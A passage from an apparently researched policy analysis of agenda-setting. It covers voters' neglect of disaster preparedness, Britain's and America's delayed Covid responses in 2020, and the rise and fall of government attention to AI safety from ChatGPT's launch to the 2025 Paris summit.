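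The choice of measure can also change a ranking. A waste dump that endangers 200 neighbours looks minor when measured by total national risk, but severe when measured by the risk to the person living closest. Toxicology cannot settle which measure matters more, because the question is partly about fairness.

The agency largely accepted the point. Thomas acknowledged that the public cares whether a risk is voluntary, familiar and fairly shared, and that the task force had left these qualities out. The 1990 committee wrote that public views of risk include values such as justice, and that science should not be the only basis for environmental policy.

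Consent, control and fairness explain the public's fear of hazardous waste well, but not the whole public ranking. Workers often have little control over the chemicals they breathe, yet the public ranked that risk only in the middle. Global warming came last, even though it is hard for any individual to avoid and harms people who did little to cause it. The more likely reason is that people were unfamiliar with it. A government that wants to respect public values still has to find out whether people ranked a risk low after considering it or just because they had heard little about it.

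### Voters who reward relief but not prevention

Polls record what people call serious, but not what they reward in elections. Disasters allow a fairly direct test of what voters reward because governments can spend money both before and after them. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, combined data on federal spending, disaster damage and votes in US counties for the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They compared each county with itself over time and allowed for national swings in each election.

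Where disaster relief spending in the three years before an election rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points of the vote. Healy and Malhotra estimate that each extra vote cost about $27,000 in relief. Spending on preparedness, such as flood defences and earthquake plans, had no detectable effect on the vote.

The federal government spent accordingly, with about $3 billion a year going to disaster relief and $195 million to preparedness from 1985 to 2004. Natural disasters caused an average of $16.5 billion of damage a year over that period. Relief spending grew from $5 per person before the 1988 election to $68 before the 2004 election. Preparedness spending fell from $1.41 per person to $0.53, although it rose to $3.55 if the total includes new grants to fire departments, most of which were meant for terrorism preparedness.

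Healy and Malhotra estimated what preparedness was worth by comparing it with later damage. Their calculation has three steps:

1. A 1% increase in preparedness spending over two election cycles, or about $6.7 million, reduced damage in the following cycle by 0.105%.
2. Damage averaged $47 billion per cycle, so the saving was about $49.4 million, or $7.37 for each extra dollar.
3. A flood wall goes on preventing damage in later cycles, but it wears out (they assumed 6% a year) and future savings are worth less today (4% a year). Each four-year cycle therefore adds about two-thirds as much as the one before.

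Adding up all the future cycles gives the value of a dollar of preparedness:

$7.37 ÷ (1.04⁴ × 1.06⁴ − 1) ≈ $15

The standard error on the 0.105% implies a range of roughly $3 to $27 for the figure, and even $3 would be a good return. That range doesn't account for doubt about the assumptions in the third step. The figure is also an average over past projects, and the next project might save less if governments had already built the most useful ones. On the other hand, it covers only damage to property and crops, not loss of life.

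Even preparedness projects that began and ended within one presidential term won no votes, so the delay in benefits does not seem to explain why voters ignored preparedness. Larger projects did no better than small ones. The clearest pattern was that relief won votes when it went directly to individuals, such as farmers paid for lost crops, but not when it funded collective work such as clearing debris. Only 0.4% of preparedness money went to individuals, so the data cannot show whether voters would reward prevention spending paid directly to them.

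A severe disaster can make prevention popular for a while. In 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans, 64% of California's voters approved $4.1 billion of borrowing for flood control, including many who lived nowhere near the levees concerned. In New Orleans, 30% of residents in late 2006 named repairing the levees and pumps as one of their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, 2% named hurricane protection as their top concern. The drop is partly due to the first survey counting two answers and the second only one, but it is too large for that to explain all of it.

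Other researchers are more hopeful about voters. WashU's *Preparation versus relief* (2021) reports on work by Bechtel and Mannino, who found that opposition to preparedness spending stems from missing or mistaken information about its advantages rather than a lack of personal experience with disasters. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, which draws on a 2022 study by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, argues that legislators underestimate public interest in preparedness and could win votes by supporting it. These findings concern what people support, whereas Healy and Malhotra studied how they voted. Both can be right if people like preparedness when asked about it but have other things in mind when they vote.

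Politicians may also be able to make prevention visible. In the late 1990s, a federal programme called Project Impact gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million for preparedness and involved local businesses and residents in the work. Between the 1996 and 2000 elections, the change in the Democrats' vote share was 1.9 points more favourable to them in these communities than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra consider this result only suggestive, because the communities may have differed from other places in other ways.

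Measures to prevent AI accidents resemble preparedness because nobody sees the accidents they prevent. If voters treat the two alike, a leader who pays for safety testing can expect little credit, while one who responds energetically after an incident may gain a lot. Governments do sometimes spend heavily on prevention, as they did on airport security after September 11, 2001, but that attack had already happened and every passenger could see the checks.

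### Who follows whom

The match between the EPA's priorities and the polls does not show whether public concern or government action came first. Public fear of waste dumps may have pushed Congress to act, but years of laws, clean-ups and official warnings may also have caused that fear. Researchers would need almost daily data on the attention of politicians and citizens to settle the question.

Barberá, Casas and colleagues (2019), in *Who Leads? Who Follows?*, sorted tweets by members of Congress and groups of citizens in 2013 and 2014 into topics, then checked whether a rise in one group's attention to a topic tended to come before or after a rise in another's. Members of Congress were more likely to follow than to lead, even after allowing for the influence of the media. But they responded more to their own party's supporters than to the general public.

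The study measures mentions and provides little evidence about laws or budgets. Its distinction between supporters and everyone else still matters for AI, because one party's most active supporters can care intensely about an issue even when a national poll shows little interest in it. The members of that party may then take it up.

Leaders can also keep focusing on an issue that most people rank lower. In a late-2025 survey by Navigator, a progressive polling project in the United States, 69% of respondents saw Republican leaders as focused on immigration, while 27% called it a top issue. The 69% figure measures people's impressions, which news coverage may have shaped, rather than how the leaders spent their time. Even so, the 42-point gap suggests that politicians don't simply follow the public's priorities. The leaders may have been following their own supporters, as Barberá and colleagues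 would predict, or pursuing a separate aim.

Expert advice also sometimes moves governments. The EPA's task force ranked ozone depletion among the most serious problems. The same year, American negotiators used the agency's risk assessment in the talks that produced the Montreal treaty limiting the chemicals responsible. Thomas credited the treaty to a broad international consensus among scientists, which EPA staff and researchers from other countries had worked to build before governments chose a policy.

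## January to March 2020: a fast-growing epidemic meets a full agenda

The ozone layer was thinning slowly enough for scientists to spend years building the consensus behind the Montreal treaty. In early 2020, governments had a few weeks to respond to a new coronavirus. In January, the British prime minister's office treated the disease as a lower priority than a railway project. By mid-March, infections in Britain were doubling about every three days, and the government was about to close the country's schools. The British case is unusually well documented because a public inquiry has obtained the private messages of the people in charge and questioned them under oath.

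### London leaves it to the health department

Expert advice began early. The Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), a panel that the British government convenes in a crisis, first met on January 22, according to *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (Hallett, 2025), the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's report on how political leaders made their decisions. Heather Hallett, a former judge, chairs the inquiry.

Lee Cain, then director of communications in Boris Johnson's office, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry on October 31, 2023 that Covid had not been among the office's top five concerns at that stage. The competing issues included Brexit, the 5G phone network, a cabinet reshuffle and HS2, a high-speed railway. Britain left the European Union on January 31, the day officials announced the country's first cases. Officials were also coming off a hard year. Helen MacNamara, then a senior civil servant, told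 the inquiry on November 1, 2023 that the pandemic had followed a change of prime minister, the suspension of Parliament and a general election.

A crowded agenda explains only part of the neglect. Cain said that departments solve the problems they can and send only the hardest to the prime minister at Number 10 Downing Street. The health department reported that Britain was among the best-prepared countries in the world, so Number 10 left the virus to the department. Matt Hancock, the health secretary, raised it early and often, but always gave assurances that plans were in place. On January 31 one of Hancock's advisers told Cain that supply chains were a worry and that the preparations might be weaker than they sounded. Cain began meeting with press officers from across government, who complained that journalists were asking questions nobody could answer.

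The assurances were wrong, and the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* calls them misleading. A problem can evidently stay off a leader's agenda if the people responsible for it say they have it under control, even when no other issue displaces it.

From February 14 to 24 Johnson took a break at Chevening, a government country house in Kent. Staff sent him no Covid updates there, openDemocracy reported in *Boris Johnson took no Covid updates during February 2020 half-term break*, although the government's emergency committee, COBR, met twice in those ten days. He missed five COBR meetings in a row in the run-up to the outbreak, according to a Sunday Times count repeated in The Week's *Coronavirus*. The Institute for Government, a think tank, points out that prime ministers don't chair every COBR meeting and that the minister most involved often does so at first. It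 still thinks Johnson's absence is worth asking about, and says the government can't avoid the question of how quickly and thoroughly he took charge of the crisis. Johnson first chaired the committee on March 2, 40 days after SAGE's first meeting and a day or two after Cain urged him to.

Even then Johnson was not convinced. On March 3 Dominic Cummings, the prime minister's chief adviser, wrote to Cain that Johnson did not think the virus was "a big deal", expected something like swine flu, and saw the main danger as talking the economy into a slump. Johnson had been warning since January that government overreaction often does more harm than the original threat would have. Cain thought this was a fair challenge in January but a mistake by March. By then the problem was on the agenda, but the harm expected from acting was delaying a decision.

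The government also had little to decide on. It published an action plan on March 3, and Cain was alarmed to hear senior people call it "the plan", since it had almost no detail and its first stage, containment, was already impossible. The Spectator's *Chris Whitty says Covid exposed a failure of imagination* reports that Whitty, England's chief medical officer, conceded that years of expensive pandemic planning had never considered a lockdown. On March 5 SAGE advised the government to plan for social restrictions, as Whitty's office pointed out in a closing statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024). Five days later Neil Ferguson, an epidemiologist at Imperial College London, emailed a paper on the timing of such measures directly to a Number 10 adviser. The inquiry's lead lawyer said on November 22, 2023 that Ferguson had been extremely keen for the prime minister to see it.

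On March 12 Cummings told Johnson that the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the government's work, had no plans and was far behind events. He later also blamed COBR, the government's emergency response system. In evidence to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), he argued that COBR works for floods and minor terrorist incidents because they are fairly small and familiar and officials have a routine for them. But its secure room bars phones and laptops, so during the pandemic the people inside could not consult live data. Cummings's account should be treated with caution because he had clashed with the civil service for years, but Cain broadly agreed with him about the Cabinet Office.

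Better estimates finally changed the policy. By March 13 it was clear that there were several times more cases than advisers had thought, and that merely slowing the spread would not stop hospitals from being overwhelmed. On March 16 the government advised people to isolate if ill and to keep their distance from others. On March 23 it ordered them to stay at home.

In *Module 2 Report*, her public statement on the findings, Hallett calls February 2020 "a lost month" and extends the criticism to the governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Like the UK government, they knew that in a reasonable worst case the virus could infect up to 80% of the population, and they too acted late. This weakens explanations based on Johnson's habits or the pressures of Brexit in London, but does not refute them, because the three governments relied heavily on London to lead.

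### Washington, trade and impeachment

President Donald Trump signed a trade deal with China on January 15, 2020. The Senate opened his impeachment trial the next day and acquitted him on February 5. In the same weeks the Democrats began choosing their candidate for the November election, and Trump held campaign rallies until March 2.

The trade talks directly affected the response. At first, dealing with the virus was a lower priority than not upsetting Beijing, according to *Crimson Contagion*, which draws on dozens of interviews as well as emails and other records.

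The effect of the impeachment is harder to establish. Mitch McConnell, who led the Senate's Republicans, said at the end of March that the trial had diverted the government's attention. Asked about this the same day, Trump doubted that the response would have been any faster without the trial. Both had an interest in their answers, but the timing is more consistent with Trump's. The trial ended more than five weeks before he declared a national emergency on March 13, so it could explain a slow response in January but hardly one in February and early March.

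Trump had also noticed the virus. On January 31 his administration barred most foreign travellers who had recently been in China. On February 7 he told the journalist Bob Woodward, in a recorded interview, that the virus was deadlier than even a severe flu, and on March 19 he admitted playing it down to avoid creating a panic. Johnson and Trump had different reasons for reassuring the public, but both feared the effects of alarm. Leaders can put off a response that looks expensive even when they know about a danger and have time to deal with it.

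Trump put Vice President Mike Pence in charge of the response on February 26. On March 16, the day Britain introduced its own advice, Trump asked Americans to avoid gatherings for 15 days. Imperial College had just projected about 2.2 million American deaths if nobody acted to slow the virus. On March 29, Trump extended the measures to April 30 at the urging of the White House's own doctors, according to The Bulwark.

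Officials also lacked information because the United States was barely testing, which kept the case count reassuringly low. The New York Times reported in its coverage of the Seattle Flu Study, a research project, that rules meant to protect privacy and health slowed the rollout of tests while other countries moved faster. The federal health agency's plan to track the virus through its existing flu monitoring was not yet under way either. Britain was also testing few people.

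The Obama administration had left a pandemic "playbook", and Trump's officials received a briefing on it in 2017. According to Just Security, a law and policy site, they never adopted it. An official said in March 2020 that newer and more detailed plans had replaced it. Even so, Government Executive's *The 3 Weeks That Changed Everything* (2020), which draws on conversations with some 30 scientists, health experts and officials, concludes that the country did not meet the challenge.

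### What a week of delay costs

The cost of waiting depends on how fast a problem grows. If a quantity doubles every *d* days, then during a delay of *t* days it grows by a factor of

2^(t/d)

If infections double every three days, a one-week delay multiplies them by 2^(7/3), or about 5.0. A government that waits a week when 10,000 people are infected will have about 50,000 infected when it acts.

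| Doubling time | 1 week's delay | 2 weeks' delay | 4 weeks' delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 5.0 times | 25 times | 645 times |
| 5 days | 2.6 times | 7.0 times | 49 times |
| 6 months | 1.03 times | 1.05 times | 1.11 times |

The figures assume that growth continues at the same pace, but no epidemic keeps that up for long, because people become cautious and eventually immune. They still show how important it is to know the doubling time. In mid-March SAGE was still assuming that cases doubled every five to six days. The blog julesandjames (2023) argues from SAGE's minutes that the panel corrected this to three days only on March 23, the day of the lockdown. Anyone using the slower figure would have thought a week's delay about half as harmful as it was.

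Most measures of AI progress change over months. A capability that doubles every six months barely changes in a week, but it grows sixteenfold during a two-year US Congress. For AI, the formula shows how outdated the facts behind a decision may be, but not how many people a delay will hurt, because a doubling on a test is not a doubling of harm.

Britain's inquiry found that if the lockdown had begun one week earlier, England would have had about 23,000 fewer deaths by July 1, 2020, a reduction of 48%. That week's delay therefore roughly doubled the toll. Given a fivefold rise in infections, the formula suggests that locking down a week earlier could have prevented up to 80% of the deaths that followed. The most likely reason for the difference is that growth had already slowed, because people began keeping their distance after the advice of March 16, and schools and pubs closed later that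 week.

An earlier Imperial College study, described in The Independent's *Covid*, had put the reduction at 57%, from 36,700 deaths to 15,700. The two results are not independent, because the inquiry's figure also comes from Ferguson's team at Imperial (Johnston, 2026, *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*).

Johnston reports the most substantial objection, from Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, two long-standing critics of lockdowns, who accuse the inquiry of presenting speculative modelling as settled historical fact. Hallett's public statement says that the delay "may have cost lives" and that the evidence "suggests" the 48% figure. But the full report says modelling has "established" the figure, in a passage that Newswav's *Covid chaos in Boris Johnson's government led to 23,000 deaths* quotes. The critics are right to object to that wording, because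 nobody can observe what would have happened if Britain had locked down on March 16. Any estimate has to assume that people would have obeyed as readily a week sooner, with fewer deaths in the news. The figure also covers deaths only up to July 1. A smaller first wave would have left more people without immunity in the autumn, so some of the deaths might have come later instead.

Other objections concern blame more than arithmetic. Johnson called Ferguson "hysterical" in a newspaper column, according to The Independent, but that doesn't address the calculation. Cummings, whom the inquiry also criticised, accused it of rewriting history by hiding how wrong the scientists had been in early 2020, the BBC reported. His objection has some merit, because if advisers learned the true doubling time only on March 23, ministers could not have acted on it a week earlier. But ministers already had SAGE's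 advice of March 5 to plan for restrictions, and by March 13 they had evidence that hospitals would fail.

The direction of the estimate is much more certain than its size. Whitty, whom some had suspected of wanting to delay, told the inquiry that with hindsight the lockdown came "a bit too late". Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, also thought Britain had moved too slowly. The BBC reported the rule he drew from this, which was to act earlier, harder and more broadly than you would like.

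### Taiwan had practised

Taiwan's leaders were also busy, with a presidential election on January 11, 2020. But on December 31, health officials had begun boarding flights from Wuhan, the Chinese city where the outbreak started, to check passengers before they got off. They opened a central command centre on January 20, a day before Taiwan confirmed its first case. By early February the government had stopped exports of face masks and was rationing them. Taiwan, with more than 23 million people, recorded seven Covid deaths in 2020 and did not order a national lockdown.

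Taiwan had learned from SARS, a related disease that spread through Asia in 2003. The authorities in Taipei sealed a hospital with about a thousand staff, patients and visitors inside. Afterwards Taiwan rewrote its disease-control law and built a permanent command centre. The vice president in 2020, Chen Chien-jen, was an epidemiologist who had been health minister during SARS. So when reports came from Wuhan, officials had the powers and the routine to act at once, and they did not have to persuade a distracted leader that the outbreak mattered.

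South Korea had learned from an outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus, which killed 38 people there in 2015 and exposed a shortage of tests. The government then changed the law so that new tests could come into use quickly in an emergency. On January 27, 2020, when the country had only a handful of cases, officials asked companies to start making Covid tests. They approved the first on February 4.

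In the newspaper column *Bumbling their way to disaster*, Birrell credits testing and isolation with saving lives in the countries that had been through SARS, and complains that Britain soon gave the strategy up. Experience of SARS was probably the main reason for the difference, but Taiwan is also an island that can control its borders, and its government had good reason to distrust reassurance from Beijing. Some places with the same experience did badly. SARS killed 44 people in Canada, which still suffered thousands of Covid deaths in spring 2020. China had the largest SARS outbreak, yet local officials in Wuhan reprimanded doctors who gave early warnings. Experience seems to help when a government has turned it into laws, staff and equipment, and maintains them.

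Countries farther away drew a different lesson from the same history. According to evidence published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), SARS killed 774 people and was over in six months; isolating the sick was enough to stop it, because people were most infectious when they had symptoms. Bird flu reached Vietnam the following year and also died out. The swine flu of 2009 was milder than many had feared. A British politician who remembered those outbreaks could reasonably conclude that such scares pass. A series of warnings about AI that come to little could likewise leave a government slower to respond than if it had heard none.

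### Total attention, and what was left of it

Once the British government acted, Covid took up nearly all its time. On March 17 the head of the civil service set up four ministerial committees as a "war cabinet", and departments across Whitehall sent senior officials to work on the virus. *10 days that changed Britain's coronavirus approach* reports insiders saying that this should have happened days or even weeks earlier. The BBC's *The private notes and secret documents that tell the inside story* reports that some 27 million people watched Johnson announce the lockdown on television. SAGE, which the government had designed for short emergencies, met 105 times over two years.

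The pandemic displaced most other government business. The government put off that May's local elections for a year, paused its review of defence and foreign policy, and delayed its public spending plans. With the United Nations, it postponed the climate summit due in Glasgow that November. Brexit negotiations continued, however, because the transition period had a legal end date of December 31, 2020, which Johnson refused to extend. Climate policy had no such deadline, and its importance was not enough to keep the summit on schedule.

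Decisions also came late once the epidemic had the government's full attention. By the autumn of 2020, advisers had predicted a second wave and tests were plentiful. Even so, Hallett found that ministers in London imposed only weak restrictions on England that autumn and passed up a short lockdown in late September or early October that might have shortened or prevented the longer one in November. She calls this repeated failure inexcusable. Scotland brought in strict local measures quickly and avoided a national lockdown that autumn. All four governments first delayed a planned reopening in good time in the spring of 2021, when the Delta variant arrived.

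Covid's time at the top of the agenda ended almost as abruptly as it began. England lifted its last legal restrictions on February 24, 2022, the day Russia invaded Ukraine. That March the White House asked Congress for another $22.5 billion for vaccines, tests and treatments. Congress passed a large spending law that included $13.6 billion for Ukraine but left out the Covid money because of a dispute over how to pay for it, so the war was not the only reason. Still, two years earlier Congress had approved a relief package of about $2.2 trillion within weeks, without insisting on finding the money first.

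Voters give politicians little credit for preparedness, and both Britain and the United States then cut back on it. Britain paused its national infection survey in March 2023. Congress let parts of the main US law on pandemic preparedness lapse that September. In March 2025 the second Trump administration moved to cancel about $11 billion in Covid-era grants to state and local health departments, arguing that the pandemic was over.

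Some of the work survived. Britain has a health security agency, founded in 2021, which held a national pandemic exercise in the autumn of 2025. The inquiry has also kept attention on the subject, which ordinary news could not do. Hallett made 19 recommendations in November 2025, and the UK government (2026) published its response on March 25. But the inquiry's third report, published the same month, found that hospitals had only just coped. A group representing bereaved families said then that the health service was in a worse position to face a pandemic than six years earlier, according to The Independent's *Covid-19 inquiry latest* (2026).

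## From ChatGPT to the Paris summit: the first wave of attention to AI, 2022 to 2025

On November 30, 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a free chatbot, and within months heads of government were talking about AI. In the autumn of 2023, President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI safety, and the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, hosted the first international summit on AI safety. In January 2025, President Trump revoked Biden's order, and three weeks later his vice president, JD Vance, told a summit in Paris that he had not come to discuss safety.

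### A product launch instead of a disaster

Some legislators were interested in AI long before most voters were. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) counted 173 pieces of legislation in the 2019–2020 US Congress that focused on AI or mentioned it. Mentions of AI in bills and congressional reports more than tripled from the previous Congress. Many of the 173 may have mentioned AI only in passing.

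ChatGPT drew the wider public's attention to AI. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) reports that online searches jumped immediately after the launch, to levels several orders of magnitude above the year before. The size of the jump is hard to interpret because the comparison includes searches for "ChatGPT", a name that hardly anyone could have searched for earlier. But other AI products, including OpenAI's image generator DALL·E, had attracted much less attention. *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests some reasons for the difference: people could try the chatbot themselves, its writing was hard to tell from a person's, and Microsoft soon built it into widely used products.

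ChatGPT's launch only partly fits Birkland's definition of a focusing event. It was sudden, and politicians learned of it at the same time as the public. But it did no visible damage to any particular place or community, and people disagreed about what harm it might cause. Campaigners and companies therefore had unusual freedom to tell governments what the problem was.

### Open letters and Senate hearings

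In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking AI companies to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Its signatories included the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Timnit Gebru and other critics replied with a statement asking for attention to concrete, short-term risks instead. In May the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

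These warnings soon reached world leaders. *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray* (O'Shaughnessy, 2023) noted that Sunak had mentioned the threat of "superintelligent" AI after meeting company heads, and that Biden had described an Oval Office discussion about whether AI could "overtake human thinking and planning". The subject had also come up at the United Nations Security Council.

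O'Shaughnessy feared that one AI problem would crowd out others. Leading developers had recently made voluntary safety commitments to the White House, but these covered only models more powerful than any then available and did little about the unreliability or economic effects of products already on sale. O'Shaughnessy also doubted that AI would keep improving at the same pace. It did, but the concern about crowding out doesn't depend on that forecast.

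A US Senate Judiciary subcommittee held six hearings on the "Oversight of AI" between May 2023 and September 2024. Leach (2026) analysed all 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*. Of the 17 people who testified at the first five hearings, eight worked for technology companies and two more were academics whom Leach also counts as part of the industry.

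Leach found three recurring ideas in what they said: AI would bring enormous benefits, nobody could stop it, and American companies were building it in line with American values. Senators often repeated these ideas. Richard Blumenthal, the Democrat who chaired the subcommittee, said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen", and compared the industry to a gold rush. Senator Chris Coons worried at the first hearing that Chinese developers were building the Communist Party's values into their models.

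Leach concludes that the industry shaped what senators thought possible. The quotations show that senators and companies talked about AI in similar ways, but not who influenced whom. Leach quotes an executive at the chipmaker NVIDIA saying that the "genie" was out of the bottle, and then Senator Cory Booker using the same image, but Booker spoke at the first hearing, four months before the executive spoke at the third. Blumenthal was also willing to regulate. In September 2023 he and the Republican Josh Hawley proposed requiring companies to get a licence to develop the most powerful models.

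That autumn Chuck Schumer, the Senate's majority leader, also held nine closed-door forums with executives, researchers and advocates. The resulting "roadmap" of May 2024 called for $32 billion a year in research spending and left most of the lawmaking to committees.

### Who led the debate in Sweden

American senators and company heads debated AI in the same room, so it is hard to see who was leading. The roles are clearer in Sweden. Bruinsma and colleagues studied 74 opinion pieces from there, and academics wrote more than twice as many of them as politicians did. People in business wrote 15, non-governmental organisations wrote ten, and academics and business people wrote four together. The number of articles rose sharply from January 2023, soon after ChatGPT came out.

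The researchers also sorted the articles by the kind of risk they discussed:

- **Long-term risk**, such as human extinction, was central to 11 articles. Academics working alone wrote eight of them, and politicians wrote none.
- **Short-term risk**, such as biased police software, was central to 31. This category grew the most after ChatGPT's release.
- **No risk** was central to the remaining 32, including at least nine of the politicians' articles.

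The numbers are small enough for one person to affect them. One author wrote all four of the mathematicians' articles on long-term risk. None of the 15 articles by computer scientists was mainly about long-term risk.

Bruinsma and colleagues conclude that academics led the Swedish debate, while politicians were relatively quiet. They contrast this with the 1980s and 1990s, when Swedish voters tended to follow their parties' representatives on computers and robots.

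The study can't establish whether the press, the public or parliament took up AI first, because it includes no opinion polls or parliamentary records. It shows only who argued about AI on the opinion pages. Swedish politicians had a reason to write little, since the European Union was already working on a law that would apply in Sweden. The European Commission had proposed its AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT's release and before most of the Swedish articles appeared.

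### Biden's order and the Bletchley summit

Biden signed the executive order on October 30, 2023. It used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make developers of the most powerful models report their safety tests to the government, and it gave agencies across the government tasks with deadlines.

On November 1 and 2, Sunak hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The organisers admitted only 100 people, from about 30 countries, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*. The final declaration had 29 signatories, including China. In the same week, the British and American governments each announced an AI Safety Institute to test advanced models.

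The war between Israel and Hamas had begun three weeks earlier and dominated the news, but it did not delay the order or the summit. Officials had prepared both for months, and neither needed legislative time. A smaller summit in Seoul followed in May 2024. Only 11 governments signed its declaration, counting the European Union as one, but leading companies promised to publish plans for managing the risks of their most advanced models.

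Even then, the administration's main concern may have been China rather than safety. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes journalists who had spoken privately with Biden's senior officials. They wrote that the officials did worry about ethics, misinformation and jobs, but that their overriding aim was to stop China from getting ahead. This account is second-hand, but it fits what the administration did. Biden restricted China's access to advanced AI chips in October 2022, the month before ChatGPT's release, and tightened the restrictions again just before leaving office.

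### Why Congress passed no law

Congress had heard the same warnings as Biden and Sunak, but it passed no general law on AI. In Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2023), a survey of senior congressional staff, 13% thought AI regulation was likely to pass that year, the same share as for a bill on banking for the marijuana industry. 82% expected a law renewing the powers of the federal aviation agency, 73% more money for Ukraine, and 61% more for border security.

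In the same Punchbowl News survey, 63% of staff said the member they worked for considered it important for Congress to prioritise legislation on AI's risks. The figure was 71% in Democratic offices and 55% in Republican ones. The gap between 63% and 13% resembles the one between prompted and open questions in opinion polls. Members could call AI important without taking time from other bills, which passing a law would have required.

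Congress had especially little time that autumn. According to Marijuana Moment's *Just 13 Percent Of Top Capitol Hill Staffers Think Marijuana Banking Bill* (2023), the survey ran from September 5 to 22, when bills Congress had to pass were competing for limited floor time. Government funding was about to run out, and 92% of the staff surveyed expected a shutdown by January. In early October the House removed its speaker, Kevin McCarthy, and then took three weeks to choose a successor.

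The staff got some forecasts wrong, as no shutdown happened that autumn and the aviation law passed only in May 2024, but they were right about AI. Punchbowl's *2023 Year in Review* (2023) reports that staff and lobbyists had consistently expected AI regulation to fail in that Congress, which ended in January 2025 without passing any such regulation.

Members also disagreed about what a law should do, and companies lobbied for narrower rules. Both may have been obstacles, along with lack of time. At the first Senate hearing, an IBM executive had argued for regulating particular uses of AI instead of the technology itself, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had proposed licences for future models. Either these disagreements or the crowded calendar would make a law less likely, so the survey can't be used to separate their effects.

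### DeepSeek and the race with China

Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. The same day, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that competed with leading American ones at a lower cost. DeepSeek said it had trained the model for less than $6 million, a figure that left out earlier research and experiments.

The dates rule out the Chinese model as the reason for revoking Biden's order. The Republican Party had promised the repeal in its 2024 platform. On January 23 Trump signed his own order, making it US policy to "enhance America's global AI dominance" (quoted in Mintz, 2025). The markets did not react sharply to DeepSeek until January 27, when US shares lost more than $1 trillion in value, according to *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek* (Meyer, 2025).

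Trump called the model "a wake-up call for our industries". David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, said it proved Trump was right to scrap Biden's rules, because China had not imposed similar ones on its companies. Meyer points out that China had recently adopted extensive safety regulations for AI.

DeepSeek gave supporters of this policy a concrete example of Chinese competition. Thierer (2025), who had long argued for light regulation, told a House committee that the model was AI's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that alarmed Americans in 1957. The senators quoted in Bloomberg Government's *China's DeepSeek AI Model Triggers Urgency, Skepticism on Hill* (2025) were more cautious. Democrat Mark Warner questioned whether the model was as powerful as DeepSeek claimed, and Republican John Cornyn relayed a suggestion that China might be lying. But they also discussed how to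 keep the United States ahead. Ideas under discussion included tighter limits on chip exports, more research money and fewer rules for industry.

Companies also benefited from describing AI as a race with China, whether or not they believed it. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) found that OpenAI, Google and other developers cited national security and competition with China to press their case when the administration asked for advice on its AI plan. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* calls the race between the United States and China largely a fiction and finds that the real contest is among mostly American companies. That is too strong, because the Chinese government had said it wanted to lead the world in AI.

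### Paris: a bigger summit with less about safety

The next summit took place in Paris on February 10 and 11, 2025. The French government had named it the "AI Action Summit" and planned it around investment and the use of AI well before DeepSeek's release. More than 1,000 people from over 100 countries attended. President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of investment in France, and Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, announced a European total of €200 billion. Most of the European money was private, as was the funding for the $500 billion data-centre project that Trump had announced in January, so governments themselves were giving up less for AI than these sums suggest.

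Vance opened by dismissing the earlier agenda: "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety." He said his subject was opportunity (The Spectator, *JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*), and warned that excessive regulation could prevent a new industrial revolution (Adamson and Madhani, 2025, *JD Vance says AI is 'on par with the invention of the steam engine'*). Europe's leaders still defended safety rules, but Macron said "We're in the race" and von der Leyen promised to cut red tape.

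CSIS counted 61 countries and regional blocs, including China, that signed the final statement. The United States and Britain did not sign. The United States reportedly objected to the statement's emphasis on international institutions, inclusivity and the environment. Britain gave nearly the opposite reason from Vance's, saying the text did too little on global governance and national security.

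The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) has one short paragraph on trust and safety, which praises the Bletchley and Seoul summits and notes the voluntary commitments made there. The only risk it promises to keep addressing is AI's effect on the reliability of information. CSIS slightly overstates the change when it suggests that safety seemed to have disappeared from the official documents. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the summit a "missed opportunity", and the Future of Life Institute urged countries not to sign the statement.

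In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, Whittlestone offers three possible reasons for the change between Bletchley and Paris: new governments, competing priorities and a stronger sense of competition over AI. A change of government best explains the revocation of Biden's order. It doesn't explain the French agenda, since Macron was president throughout. France wanted investment and a leading place in the industry, so competition is the more likely explanation there. DeepSeek strengthened a concern about competition that the American and French governments already had.

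### What lapsed and what lasted

The largest loss was the duty to report safety tests to the US government, which lasted less than 15 months. The six-month pause never happened. Safety also stopped being the main theme of the summits, although researchers and officials still discussed it at side events in Paris.

The testing institutes survived by changing their names. Britain's became the AI Security Institute days after the Paris summit, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. The new names reflected what each government now wanted from its institute. Whittlestone argues that work like theirs also appeals to governments that care little about AI safety, because it helps them follow where the technology is going and defend against foreign threats.

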